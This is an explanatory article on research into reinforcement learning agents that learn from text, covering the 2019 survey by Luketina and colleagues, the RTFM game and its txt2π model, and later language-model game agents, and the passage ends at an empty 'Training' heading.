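# Meta FAIR London's research on reinforcement learning informed by natural language

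## Background: learning from reward, learning from text, and the researchers involved

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn the most reward over time. Some researchers also give the agent text, such as an instruction, a game manual, or a description of how a monster moves. In 2019 and 2020, a group at the London office of Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the laboratory of the company now named Meta, made the case for this approach together with colleagues at the University of Oxford and elsewhere.

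The researchers base their case for learning from text on two papers. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) reviewed the field and argued that agents should learn from text as well as from reward. In *RTFM*, Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019) built a game whose rules change every time, so an agent can win reliably only by reading them. The goals in both papers are efficient learning and generalisation, which means succeeding in environments the agent did not meet in training, and neither paper contains a safety argument.

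### Learning from reward

In a simple example game, an agent starts on square 3 of a five-square corridor, with a sword on square 1 and a goblin on square 5. The agent can step left or right, and it picks up the sword by stepping onto it. Walking into the goblin with the sword wins the game and earns a reward of +1. Walking into it unarmed ends the game with a reward of −1. All other steps earn nothing.

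RL researchers write such a game as a Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states, each consisting of the agent's square and whether it holds the sword. A is the set of actions, left and right. The transition function T gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another. In the corridor these probabilities are all 0 or 1, but they would not be if the goblin wandered. R is the reward function. The environment dynamics are the rules for how the world responds to actions, including what happens when an agent with the sword meets the goblin.

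The agent picks its actions by a policy, π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In most recent work the policy is a neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

Σ γ^k r_(k+1) = r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + …, with k running from 0 upwards

Here r_1 is the reward after the first step, and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. The shortest winning route is two steps left and four steps right, so the +1 arrives as r_6. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.9^5, about 0.59. An agent that takes four extra steps gets 0.9^9, about 0.39, and one that charges the goblin unarmed gets −0.9, so the best policy is one that wins quickly.

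Nobody tells the agent any of this. It starts out moving more or less at random, which is good enough in the corridor, since random steps reach the sword before the goblin half the time. But if a game rewarded only one exact sequence of twenty left-or-right moves, random play would find it about once in a million attempts. Even in easier games, a single reward at the end doesn't show which of the earlier moves led to it. Luketina and colleagues say RL methods need millions or billions of interactions. For RTFM, Zhong and colleagues trained their agent for 100 million frames on the simplest version of the game, played on a six-by-six grid.

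RL agents of the late 2010s also often failed when a task changed only slightly. Suppose the designer of the corridor flips one rule, so that the goblin now loses only to an unarmed opponent. The trained agent will still walk left, fetch the sword, walk right and lose every time, because nothing it can observe has changed. Its network learned under a single set of rules, and training never rewarded it for representing the rule separately from the behavior the rule produced. More trial and error would eventually fix this, but it would again take many attempts. A note on the wall reading "goblins fear only bare hands" would also fix it, if the agent could use the note.

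### Grounding, and what language models offered in 2019

To use the note, the agent has to connect "goblin" with the thing on square 5 and "bare hands" with the state of carrying nothing. Learning which things, events or actions in an environment a piece of text refers to is called grounding. An RL agent usually has to learn this from the same sparse reward that teaches it to play, which makes its already slow learning even slower. Luketina and colleagues found that most researchers had used synthetic language, partly to limit this difficulty. A program generates synthetic language from a simple grammar and a small vocabulary.

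Pre-trained language models could supply some of the reading skill in advance. These are networks trained on large amounts of general text and then used for other tasks. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, was trained to predict hidden words from the context on both sides. It produced a vector, a list of numbers, for each word in its context, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Luketina and colleagues give the example of "scorpion" and "spider", which both appear near "venomous" and "exoskeleton". A classifier that has seen only spiders labelled as arachnids can then label a scorpion correctly too.

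By 2019 this kind of transfer worked well for syntax and, to some extent, for meaning, in tasks such as text classification. An agent that had learned to obey "fetch a stick" might similarly cope with "grab a stick and come back". There were also early signs that a large enough language model could attempt tasks it had not been specifically trained for. But the vectors come from text alone. BERT places "scorpion" near "spider" without linking either word to an image on a game screen, and Luketina and colleagues accepted that pre-trained representations would not by themselves ground an unseen object or action.

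### Earlier agents that learned with text

In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014), which predates BERT, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay gave a program the 2,083-sentence official manual of Civilization II, a strategy game in which players found cities, develop technologies and fight over a map. The game is far too large for blind trial and error because a player controls about 18 units with some 15 possible actions each, or roughly 10^21 combinations per turn.

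At each step of the game, their program chose its moves by simulating 500 continuations, each 20 steps long, and judging each one by the ratio of its own score to its opponent's. From these outcomes it learned an action-value function Q(s, a), an estimate of how good action a is in state s. The neural network that computed Q also took the manual's text as input. It picked out the sentence most relevant to the current situation, labelled each word as describing an action, a state or neither, and combined the labelled words with facts about the game. With a sentence about irrigating land near a city, for instance, it could learn to link the word "irrigate" to the action of that name. The program learned the language analysis and the play together from the simulated scores, without human annotation of the manual.

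The program won 65.4% of full-length games against the game's built-in computer opponent, while the best version without text won 31.5%. Conference papers from 2011 had reported higher rates for all versions because of a bug that crashed the game more often when the program was losing. Branavan and colleagues used a quicker test for most of their analysis, counting only wins within the first 100 steps. On that test, the program won 53.7% of games with the manual and 26.1% without it.

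They also ran a control in which the manual's words were shuffled at random, and that version won 40.3%. About half of the apparent benefit of reading therefore remained without a readable manual, presumably because the larger network helped by itself. The content of the manual accounts for the remaining 13 points or so. This gain came early in the game, when a manual for first-time players is most useful. A program that lost access to the text after step 50 did just as well as one that kept it. These experiments did not test generalisation, because the program learned afresh in each game, always from the same starting position and under the same rules.

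Narasimhan, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2017), in *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether text would help an agent that had learned one game to learn another. They showed gameplay videos to online workers and asked them to describe individual entities. The workers' descriptions, such as "Red scorpion that moves up and down", explain how the world behaves but give no advice on how to play. The agent's input represented each occupied grid square with two vectors, one for the entity's identity and one computed from its description.

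These vectors fed a network that imitates value iteration, a classical planning method. With Z standing for the set of descriptions, the method repeats two steps:

Q(s, a, Z) ← Σ T(s′|s, a, Z) [R(s′, Z) + γ V(s′, Z)], summing over the possible next states s′

V(s, Z) ← the highest Q(s, a, Z) over all actions a

The value of an action is the reward in the state it leads to plus the discounted value of continuing from there, averaged over the possible next states. The text provides information about the transition function T and the reward function R. If "moves up and down" helps the network predict where a scorpion will go, the same phrase should help with an unfamiliar creature in the next game. The network's layers approximate the value calculation without representing T explicitly.

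The table gives the average reward over all of training on the new game and the reward once learning had levelled off. The agent trained from scratch used a standard network without the planning layers.

| Old game → new game | Measure | From scratch | Transfer without text | Transfer with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends & Enemies → faster version | Average | 0.88 | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| | Levelled off | 1.46 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
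| Friends & Enemies → Freeway | Average | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| | Levelled off | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Bomberman → Boulderchase | Average | 8.16 | 9.84 | 11.17 |
| | Levelled off | 10.67 | 12.22 | 12.08 |

Text raised the average in all three cases but barely changed the final level, so the agents with descriptions learned faster without becoming better players. When Narasimhan and colleagues trained one agent on twenty variants of a game at once, the descriptions made little difference (1.37 against 1.35).

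The set-up also spared the agent much of the work of reading, because each description came attached to its entity and the agent never had to work out which sentence was about which creature. The agent also continued to train with reward in the new game. Word vectors pre-trained on other text did no better than vectors learned from scratch, and sometimes did worse. This result gives little support to the hopes that people later placed in pre-trained models, but the descriptions contained only 286 distinct words, so outside knowledge had little to add.

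Text can also set the goal. To reward an agent for following the instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks", somebody has to write code that recognises every valid L, in any position or orientation. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) replaced that code with a second neural network. Their method, AGILE, trains a reward model D(c, s) to estimate the probability that state s fulfils instruction c, using instructions paired with pictures of finished goals as positive examples and states the agent has just visited as negative ones. The agent earns a reward of 1 when D exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

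A problem with this scheme is that as the agent improves, more of the states it visits fulfil the instruction, yet the reward model trains on them as failures. The researchers used a crude but effective remedy. In the best runs, they discarded the 75% of visited states that looked most like successes and used only the rest as negative examples.

In a small grid world with 990 possible instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square, AGILE agents succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on a hand-programmed reward. AGILE agents did equally well on instructions held back from training, although most of these experiments used a formal notation instead of English. Building shapes was harder, and human judges counted 58% of 200 attempts as correct. The agent succeeded 92% of the time when the grid held only the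 four blocks it needed, and 24% when the grid also held four blocks of another colour.

Bahdanau and colleagues then changed the physics by making red squares immovable. Success on the affected instructions fell from 98% to 52%. Further training with the old reward model, now frozen, raised it to 69.3%. The reward model had transferred to the new physics better than the agent's policy had. But the agent had to learn the new physics by trial and error, since no text described it. Zhong and colleagues noted that earlier work had varied either the goal or the dynamics while keeping the other fixed, and they designed RTFM to change both at once.

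### The researchers and institutions

The survey has eight authors from Oxford, FAIR, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and University College London (UCL). The connection to Oxford was the research group of Shimon Whiteson, one of the eight. The group's page, WhiRL, lists Jelena Luketina, Gregory Farquhar and Jakob Foerster as doctoral students and Tim Rocktäschel as a postdoctoral researcher. Rocktäschel later managed the reinforcement learning team at FAIR London, according to his biography on London Tech Week's *Tim Rocktaschel* page. He listed both FAIR and UCL as his affiliations on the survey. Jacob Andreas was the author from MIT.

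Edward Grefenstette co-authored the survey and RTFM, as well as the earlier AGILE paper, which he worked on at DeepMind with Jan Leike. He had moved to FAIR by the time AGILE was finished.

Victor Zhong, the first author of RTFM, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington and did the work during an internship at FAIR. The paper thanks "the FAIR London team" for feedback and support. In his doctoral thesis, *Reading to Learn*, which includes RTFM as its second chapter, Zhong (2023) thanked Sebastian Riedel for letting him into the "FAIR London family" and traced much of the thesis to his early work with Rocktäschel and Grefenstette. Zhong is now an assistant professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada, according to the university's *Victor Zhong* page. Rocktäschel is a professor at UCL and a founder of the London company Recursive Superintelligence, as Pratty (2026) reported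 in *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m*.

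## The 2019 survey: its argument, its findings and what came of them

Luketina and colleagues published their nine-page survey in the proceedings of the 2019 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They reviewed earlier work and argued that researchers should put less effort into agents that follow instructions and more into agents that learn from manuals, wikis and other text that people write for their own purposes.

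### The argument

Learning from reward alone is slow and often generalises poorly. Much of the knowledge an agent lacks already exists in writing. Players have written walkthroughs and strategy guides for many of the games researchers use as tests, and websites explain how to do everyday tasks. By 2019, pre-trained language models had shown that knowledge from general text carries over from one language task to another. Luketina and colleagues concluded that agents should use text as well, especially where interaction is expensive and people can easily put the relevant knowledge into words.

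The first two steps are hard to dispute. The move from language tasks to action is much less certain, because an agent also has to ground the words. The survey's closest evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers had trained systems to match pictures to the word vectors of their labels. Such a system could sometimes recognise a kind of object missing from its training pictures, because the vector for the object's name was close to those for familiar names. But it needed many labelled pictures to learn this, and it only named objects, whereas an agent must also know what to do with them.

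The survey contains no experiment that would close this gap, and Luketina and colleagues acknowledged that grounding remained a significant challenge. Based on preliminary results from a language model OpenAI had released that year, they hoped that a fairly small set of instructions or descriptions would be enough to ground the rest. Results from RL itself were less encouraging. Narasimhan and colleagues had found no benefit from pre-trained word vectors, and Zhong and colleagues soon found that adding BERT did not help on RTFM.

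Luketina and colleagues blamed the test environments, which they considered too artificial for real-world text to help much. The small vocabulary of Narasimhan and colleagues' descriptions is consistent with that view. But if the environments were at fault, failures in them were little evidence against the survey's argument, so nobody could test it properly until someone built richer ones.

### Two ways of sorting the field

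Luketina and colleagues sort the literature by the role language plays in a task and by how closely the text relates to that task. They illustrate both distinctions with a platform game containing keys, skulls and ladders.

In language-conditional RL, the task itself requires the agent to use language. The survey gives the example of directions to go down the ladder, walk right at once to avoid falling off the conveyor belt, then jump to the yellow rope. An agent whose task is to follow these directions has to read them. The category also includes dialogue and text games such as Zork, in which the player reads descriptions and types commands.

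In language-assisted RL, the agent could solve the task without language but learns more easily with it. A note that a key opens a door of its own colour saves the agent from trying every key on every door. Another example is a note that the player should jump over skulls that roll and walk under skulls that bounce. Without that note, an agent could still learn what to do through repeated deaths.

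All of these texts are task-dependent because they are about this particular game. Task-independent text can come from anywhere. An example is a sentence about needing the correct key to open a lock. A language model trained on many such sentences will associate "key" with "lock" and "open" before the agent has seen the game, but it won't have learned from them that colours matter in this one.

Luketina and colleagues say that language-conditional and language-assisted tasks overlap. Directions that lead past the conveyor belt are part of the task if the game rewards the agent for following them, but merely helpful if it rewards only reaching the treasure. The researchers also note that instructions often help an agent by breaking a task into parts or by providing extra rewards along the way.

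### Trends and recommendations

Luketina and colleagues identified five trends:

- Researchers had studied language-conditional tasks more than language-assisted ones.
- They had used task-dependent text more often than task-independent text.
- Only a handful of papers on task-dependent text dealt with unstructured descriptions, such as a manual, as opposed to instructions.
- Few papers used the structure of language to organise an agent's plans or to build complex representations out of simpler ones.
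- Even in research on instruction following, natural language was not yet the standard, and many researchers relied on synthetic language.

The survey gives no counts, so these are the judgements of well-read specialists, not measurements. The emphasis on instructions persisted, however. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) still described most earlier work on language input to AI systems as concerned with instructions.

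The first recommendation was to learn from naturally occurring text, particularly descriptions. Sumers and colleagues later gave this some theoretical support. In their model, a speaker knows which features make a mushroom valuable and helps a listener choose from three mushrooms at a time. The speaker can either instruct the listener to pick a particular mushroom or describe the value of one feature, such as being green. Instructions work best when the listener will choose only once. Over a longer series of choices, descriptions do better, because the mushroom named in an instruction is often absent and the listener then has to pick at random. But the model assumes that both parties already agree on what the words refer to, which leaves out the grounding problem.

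Luketina and colleagues also recommended wider use of pre-trained models, because they contain some common sense about the world. A good language model should assign a higher probability to "get the green apple from the ..." than to the same sentence with "apple" and "tree" swapped. An agent might use such knowledge to guess which objects go together and what people do with them.

To benefit from this knowledge, an agent needs an environment that resembles the world people write about. Luketina and colleagues suggested extending simulated houses, where a microwave can open and a car belongs in the garage, or using Minecraft, where players can build an almost unlimited range of structures. They also wanted environments whose goals, rewards and dynamics change, since standard benchmarks usually have one fixed reward function or only a few.

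Richer environments would also produce more realistic language. In ordinary text, a few words are very common and most are rare. In a small synthetic language, every word appears often and in many situations, so the agent gets plenty of evidence about what each one refers to but little practice with words it has seen only once or twice.

The first steps that Luketina and colleagues proposed are in some tension with these aims. They accepted that early research might need fairly structured text, and suggested environments with complex but still synthetic language about dynamics or strategy. RTFM partly meets that more modest request.

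### How other researchers took it up

A year later, Madureira and Schlangen (2020) used the survey's split between language-conditional and language-assisted RL to introduce their own review, *An Overview of Natural Language State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*. They focused on how researchers represent an agent's state when it consists of text or includes it. They found that papers often failed to define this representation or justify their choices, which made results hard to compare. They also asked for representations more firmly grounded in the environment, a problem that still had no general solution.

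*A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas, 2022) reviews one branch of the field. Its title is almost identical to the 2019 survey's.

The effect of the survey's call for new environments is harder to trace. In 2020, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues turned the dungeon game NetHack into an RL environment in *The NetHack Learning Environment*. The player descends through more than 50 levels, newly generated for each game, to retrieve an amulet and escape with it. Nardelli, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel worked on both this paper and the survey.

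NetHack is a fantasy game, but many of its objects behave in familiar ways. Water rusts metal armour and ruins scrolls. Grease protects against both, and a towel wipes it off. The player can also use the towel as a blindfold when fighting Medusa, whose gaze kills. Someone who already knows about rust, grease and Medusa has an advantage. The game describes events in written messages, and its players have compiled a large wiki. Because the levels change, the wiki mostly explains how things behave instead of giving a route. The survey recommended this kind of descriptive text.

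Küttler and colleagues cite the survey twice, first when they say that NetHack's dynamics and messages pose a challenge for language-conditioned RL, and again when they suggest that the game's documentation could help agents generalise and learn from fewer attempts. But they never present the environment as a response to the survey's call, and most of their paper is about exploration, speed and generalisation. They also suggest using the wiki for "language-assisted RL" along the lines of RTFM. An agent cannot win RTFM reliably without reading, so it seems that even the people who wrote the survey did not apply its categories strictly.

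Küttler and colleagues also did not test whether reading helps. Their agents received the symbols on the map and 21 numbers, such as position and health, but not the game's messages or the wiki. After a billion steps of training to maximise the game score, the agent playing a monk reached dungeon level 5.4 on average. The researchers thought that machine learning would not be able to win the game regularly in the foreseeable future.

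### The language-model agents of 2025 and 2026

Luketina and colleagues suggested that, in the longer term, an agent could consult a pre-trained language model while planning. For example, it could give the model the words "to open the door, I need to..." and let it supply "turn the handle". They expected such an agent to learn faster than one that started from nothing, if it could reason and plan in natural language. They knew of one small step in this direction, by Hengyuan Hu and colleagues (2019), who had trained one network to write instructions for a strategy game and another to carry them out.

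Recent agents do draw on knowledge from general text, and they do plan in words. But Luketina and colleagues imagined the language model as a component that the agent would consult. In many agents of 2025 and 2026, the language model is itself the policy. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, write the choice of an action as

a_t ~ π_θ(· | u, s_t)

Here u is the task instruction, s_t is the record of all earlier actions and observations, and θ stands for the language model's weights. Each action a_t contains reasoning and a command to the environment, so the same network produces both the thought that a door has a handle and the decision to turn it. The older division of labour is also still used. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, describe some game agents that plan in language and act through ready-made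 high-level commands, and others that operate the keyboard and mouse directly.

Many of these agents also face an easier version of the grounding problem. Davide Paglieri and colleagues, including Foerster and Rocktäschel, released *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on six games from RL research. The survey had recommended two of them, BabyAI and TextWorld, for reuse. The hardest is NetHack. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, the model receives a list of valid actions and a written description of its surroundings, such as "You see a key 1 step to the right". The benchmark's programmers have therefore already connected the word "key" to the object. The models tested in 2024 did worse when they also received images of the games.

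BALROG scores run from 0 to 100. In Crafter, a survival game, the score is the percentage of 22 milestones that the agent reaches. In NetHack, it is the percentage of human games reaching the same dungeon and experience levels that ended in victory. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMem*, quote leaderboard averages for Google's Gemini 3 Pro of 57.3% on Crafter and 6.8% on NetHack. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, report that the leaderboard's highest score for a single NetHack game is 20.61%, from five attempts by a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

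These models probably learned NetHack's conventions from their training text, so a lack of written knowledge does not explain why the game is still hard for them. A game can take over 10,000 actions, and an agent has to keep track of what it has done. Fox and colleagues gave their agent a complete log of its observations and actions, which it could search by writing code. Using GPT-5.6, it reached 25.66% in its best first game and 40.8% in its best series of five. Averaged over ten such series, the best score was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. But the random seed stayed the same within each series, so the agent may have benefited from playing the same dungeon again.

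Wu and colleagues found similar gains with a much smaller model. They raised its Crafter score from 25.0% to 51.4% and its NetHack score from 0.4% to 1.9% by improving how it kept and consulted notes, without retraining the part that chose the game actions. Luketina and colleagues had discussed how an agent might find useful passages in a manual, but not in a record of its own experience.

With such a record, a language model can also learn rules that nobody has written down. Fox and colleagues tested their method on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 94.6% on a measure that compares the number of actions with a human baseline. The model could work out these games quickly, whatever it had learned from general text.

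Generalisation remains a problem when researchers train such agents further by RL. Xi and colleagues made copies of two small language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and trained each copy in one of five text-based environments. They then tested every copy in all five. The table gives the results for the larger model.

| Training environment | Score there before training | Score there after training | Average change in the other four |
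|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.59 | 86.50 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA (questions answered by searching) | 31.19 | 46.12 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | 33.63 | 80.88 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 26.56 | 92.00 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 67.00 | 88.79 | −3.23 |

On average, the larger model gained about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.44 points elsewhere, while the smaller model gained about 51 and 3.32. Skills transferred between similar tasks, and training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07. Training on BabyAI cut it to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI listing the available actions at every step, which the agent came to depend on. Larger models may transfer better, but these results show that starting from a language model does not by itself prevent the narrow learning criticized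 in the survey. Training in several environments, one after another or all together, gave much better results across the set.

A third kind of agent uses the language model only before play begins. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave coding agents a description of a game, an interface to it and an empty file, and asked them to write a program that would play without further help from the model. One of the games was an unpublished dungeon game, so no guide to it could have been in the training data. Programs by GPT-6 Astra won 97.9% of the test games. When agents had to write the program in one go from the description, without playing, the best model's programs averaged no more than 27%. Access to the game added 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model.

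## RTFM: a game that requires reading, and the model built to play it

Unlike earlier tasks, RTFM changes both the goal and the environment dynamics from one game to the next. Zhong and colleagues argued that the two tend to change together in practice, so an agent has to work out which rules matter for its current goal and ignore the rest.

### The rules of the game

In RTFM (Read to Fight Monsters), the agent moves around a 6×6 or 10×10 grid that also contains two monsters and two weapons. Each monster has an element, such as fire or poison, and belongs to a team. Each weapon has a modifier, such as "fanatical" or "arcane", which makes it effective against one element.

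The agent picks up a weapon by stepping onto its square. It can hold only one, so picking up a second means dropping the first. Stepping onto a monster's square starts a fight. If the agent fights the right monster with the right weapon, it wins and receives a reward of +1. Any other fight loses the game and earns −1. Dainese, Marttinen and Ilin (2023) point out in *Reader* that the steps before the fight earn nothing, so the agent gets no credit for picking up the correct weapon until it uses the weapon in a fight.

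In the full game the monsters also move. At each step, a monster moves towards the agent with 60% probability and otherwise moves at random, so the agent may have to dodge one monster while it fetches a weapon to use against the other.

At every step the agent receives a goal, a document describing the rules of the current episode, a note of what it is carrying, and the grid. The grid is also made of words, so a square might contain "fire goblin". The agent then chooses one of five actions.

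### A worked episode

In the first example that Zhong and colleagues give, the goal is "Defeat the Order of the Forest". The grid contains a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer. The document's sentences, which come in random order, contain the following information:

| Subject | Information in the document |
|---|---|
| Members of the Order of the Forest | goblin, jaguar, lynx |
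| Members of the Star Alliance | bat, panther, wolf |
| Members of the Rebel Enclave | jackal, spider, warg |
| Modifiers that beat fire | fanatical, shimmering |
| Modifiers that beat poison | arcane, blessed |
| Modifiers that beat cold | gleaming, mysterious |
| Modifiers that beat lightning | Grandmaster's, Soldier's |

To win, the agent has to complete seven steps:

1. It identifies the target team from the goal, the Order of the Forest.
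2. It finds the members of that team in the document: goblin, jaguar and lynx.
3. It checks which of them is on the grid, and finds a goblin whose element is fire.
4. It returns to the document to find what beats fire, which is any fanatical or shimmering weapon.
5. It checks the grid for such a weapon and finds the fanatical sword.
6. It picks up the sword.
7. It fights the fire goblin.

The trained agent in the example reaches the sword in the fifth frame. By the tenth it is chasing the goblin while evading the bat, and it wins in the eleventh.

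The poison bat is a distractor, and the arcane hammer is the weapon that would defeat it. They make it hard to win with only part of the information. An agent that used only the sentences about elements could match the sword to the goblin and the hammer to the bat, but it would have to guess which monster to fight. An agent that used only the goal and the sentences about teams could identify the goblin as the target but would have to guess the weapon. Either agent would win about half of its games at best, and one that guessed both the monster and the weapon would win about a quarter.

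An agent can work out the answer and still lose. In another of the paper's examples, the agent avoids the lightning shaman it is supposed to defeat because it has not yet reached the arcane spear. The monsters corner it before it gets the spear, and it loses the fight.

### Why memorising fails

The game draws new teams and weaknesses for every episode. In the next episode, fanatical weapons may beat poison monsters instead of fire monsters, and the goblin may belong to a team that the agent should leave alone, so a habit of attacking goblins with fanatical swords would be of little use. *Read to Fight Monsters*, Facebook AI's short public account of the project, gives this as the reason for changing the dynamics every time.

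RTFM has more than 2 million possible environments even if the wording of the text stays the same. Different wordings raise the number to 200 million, and shuffling the sentences produces more than 15 billion distinct documents. But 100 million frames of training are enough for millions of short games, so an agent could still encounter some sets of rules more than once.

Zhong and colleagues guarded against this by ensuring that no assignment of monsters, teams, modifiers and elements appears in both the training and evaluation games. An agent that does well in the evaluation games must therefore have learned some general way of using the document. The split tests new combinations of words seen in training, but not new vocabulary.

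### Easier versions and simplified language

The full game is hard to learn from scratch, so Zhong and colleagues also built easier versions. They could shrink the grid, keep the monsters still, or give each team only one monster and each element only one modifier. With this last change, the document names only one candidate, so the agent doesn't have to check which of several is present.

They could also simplify the language. The simple version replaces sentences such as "Fire monsters are weak against gleaming items" with "gleaming beats fire". Dainese and colleagues noticed that this version also keeps the sentences in a fixed order, with cold monsters always first and the Star Alliance always last. An agent can then learn where in the document to find a fact, which is easier than recognising the right sentence by its content.

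The more natural version still uses templates, but people wrote them. Zhong and colleagues collected 12 for the goal, 10 for statements about teams and 10 for statements about weaknesses. For each statement, the program picks a template at random and fills in the names. This varies the phrasing but not the names. Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021) note in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that a goblin, for example, is always called "goblin".

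The grid also names creatures with the same words as the document. Both occurrences of "goblin" start out as the same vector, so the agent doesn't have to learn which creature the word refers to. This removes a large part of the grounding problem, but the agent still has to learn how being a goblin, or being weak against fanatical weapons, should affect its next move.

The texts are also short. They average 31 words and have a vocabulary of 262, according to *SILG* (Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that combines RTFM with four other environments. A human player who had spent up to half an hour learning the game won every recorded episode, in six steps on average.

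### How txt2π reads

Zhong and colleagues designed a neural network called txt2π, or "text to policy", for this game. The network has to combine the goal, the document and the grid, since no two of them provide enough information.

The network represents each word as a vector of 30 numbers and passes each text through a bidirectional long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM processes a sequence one word at a time and keeps a running memory of earlier words. A bidirectional LSTM does this in both directions, so the resulting vector for each word also reflects the words around it. "Fanatical" in a sentence about fire monsters therefore gets a different vector from "fanatical" in a sentence about poison monsters.

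The network then condenses the goal into a single vector by a method known as attention. It gives every word a score and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. Scores of 3, 1 and 1, for example, become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The summary is the weighted average of the word vectors:

c_goal = Σ a_i h_i, with a_i = softmax(w · h_i + b)

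Here h_i is the vector for word i, a_i is its weight, and w and b are numbers that the network learns. A similar calculation summarises the inventory.

For the document, the scores depend on the goal. The network compares each word vector in the document with the goal summary by taking their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions:

c_doc = Σ a_i h_i, with a_i = softmax(c_goal · h_i)

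In the worked episode, a well-trained network should give most of the weight to the sentence about the Order of the Forest. The vector c_doc would then mainly contain information about goblins, jaguars and lynxes.

This covers the first two of the seven steps. The next steps depend on what is on the grid, so the network needs a way to combine the text with the grid and then read the document again.

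### Combining text and grid: FiLM and FiLM²

The network represents each square of the grid as a set of numbers. It adds together the vectors of the words in the square, such as "fire" and "goblin", and attaches the square's horizontal and vertical distance from the agent. A convolution then computes new features for each square from its numbers and those of the eight squares around it. One feature might be high wherever there is a goblin.

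The text can change the strength of these features through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, developed it to answer questions about pictures, such as how many objects of a certain colour and shape they contain. The network uses the question to compute a scale γ and a shift β for each feature F, then replaces F with γF + β.

Scaling mattered much more than shifting. When Perez and colleagues replaced each scale in a trained network with its average over the training data, accuracy fell by 65.4%. Doing the same with the shifts lowered it by only 1.0%. Many of the scales computed from the questions were close to zero, which switched off features irrelevant to the answer.

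Zhong and colleagues use a slightly different form. With x for the text vector and X for the grid features, a layer first computes

γ = W_γ x + b_γ

β = W_β x + b_β

V_vis = ReLU((1 + γ) · Conv(X) + β)

The matrices W and the vectors b are learned. Conv is the convolution, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the scale is now 1 + γ, a γ of zero leaves the feature's strength unchanged.

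Suppose that a feature responds to goblins and has a value of 2 on the goblin's square and 0.5 on the bat's. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Text | γ | β | Goblin's square | Bat's square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goblin is on the target team | 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 × 2 − 1 = 4 | 2.5 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.25 |
| The goblin is on another team | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 × 2 − 0.5 = −0.1, which becomes 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.4, which becomes 0 |

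In the first episode, the text doubles the signal from the goblin and halves the weak signal from the bat, while in the second it suppresses both. So the same grid can lead to different behavior depending on the document.

FiLM works in one direction only, and it applies the same scale and shift to a feature on every square. Zhong and colleagues added the reverse operation, in which the grid modulates the text, and called the combined layer FiLM²:

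Γ = Conv_γ(X)

B = Conv_β(X)

V_text = ReLU((1 + Γ) · (W_text x + b_text) + B)

Here the scale Γ and the shift B come from the grid, so they differ from square to square. Suppose a text feature is 2, B is zero, and Γ is 0.5 on the goblin's square and −1 on the bat's. The feature then becomes 3 on the goblin's square and 0 on the bat's, which in effect attaches the text to the one square where it is relevant.

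The layer then adds the two results and produces a summary:

V = V_vis + V_text

s = MaxPool(V)

If the two invented examples belong to the same feature in the first episode, V is 4 + 3 = 7 on the goblin's square and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 on the bat's. Max-pooling keeps only the highest value of each feature across the grid, so s contains 7. That value indicates that something relevant is on the grid, but not which square it is on.

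### Five rounds of reading

The network has five FiLM² layers in a row. Each one receives the grid features from the previous layer, together with the distances from the agent. Its text input consists of four parts:

T^(i) = [c_goal; c_inv; c_doc; attend(H, s^(i−1))]

The first three summarize the goal, the inventory and the goal-related part of the document, and are the same in every layer. The fourth is recomputed in each layer from H, a second encoding of the document made by a separate, larger LSTM. The previous layer's visual summary determines which words in H are weighted most heavily. Facebook AI describes this as reading the document selectively at each stage of the reasoning.

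In the worked episode, an early layer could combine the list of team members with the grid and respond strongly to the fire goblin. That layer's summary would contain information about fire, which could direct the next lookup to the sentence about fanatical and shimmering weapons. A later layer could then pick out the fanatical sword. The architecture allows this sequence but does not require it, and nobody tells the network which sentence to use at which stage.

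After the fifth layer, the final summary goes into two small networks. One produces the policy, a probability for each of the five actions. The other estimates the value of the current situation, meaning the return the agent can expect from there. The final summary no longer contains a map of the grid, so the agent depends on the distances supplied to each layer to choose a direction. For example, a feature can respond to "the correct sword, two squares to the left", and max-pooling will preserve that response.

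### Training

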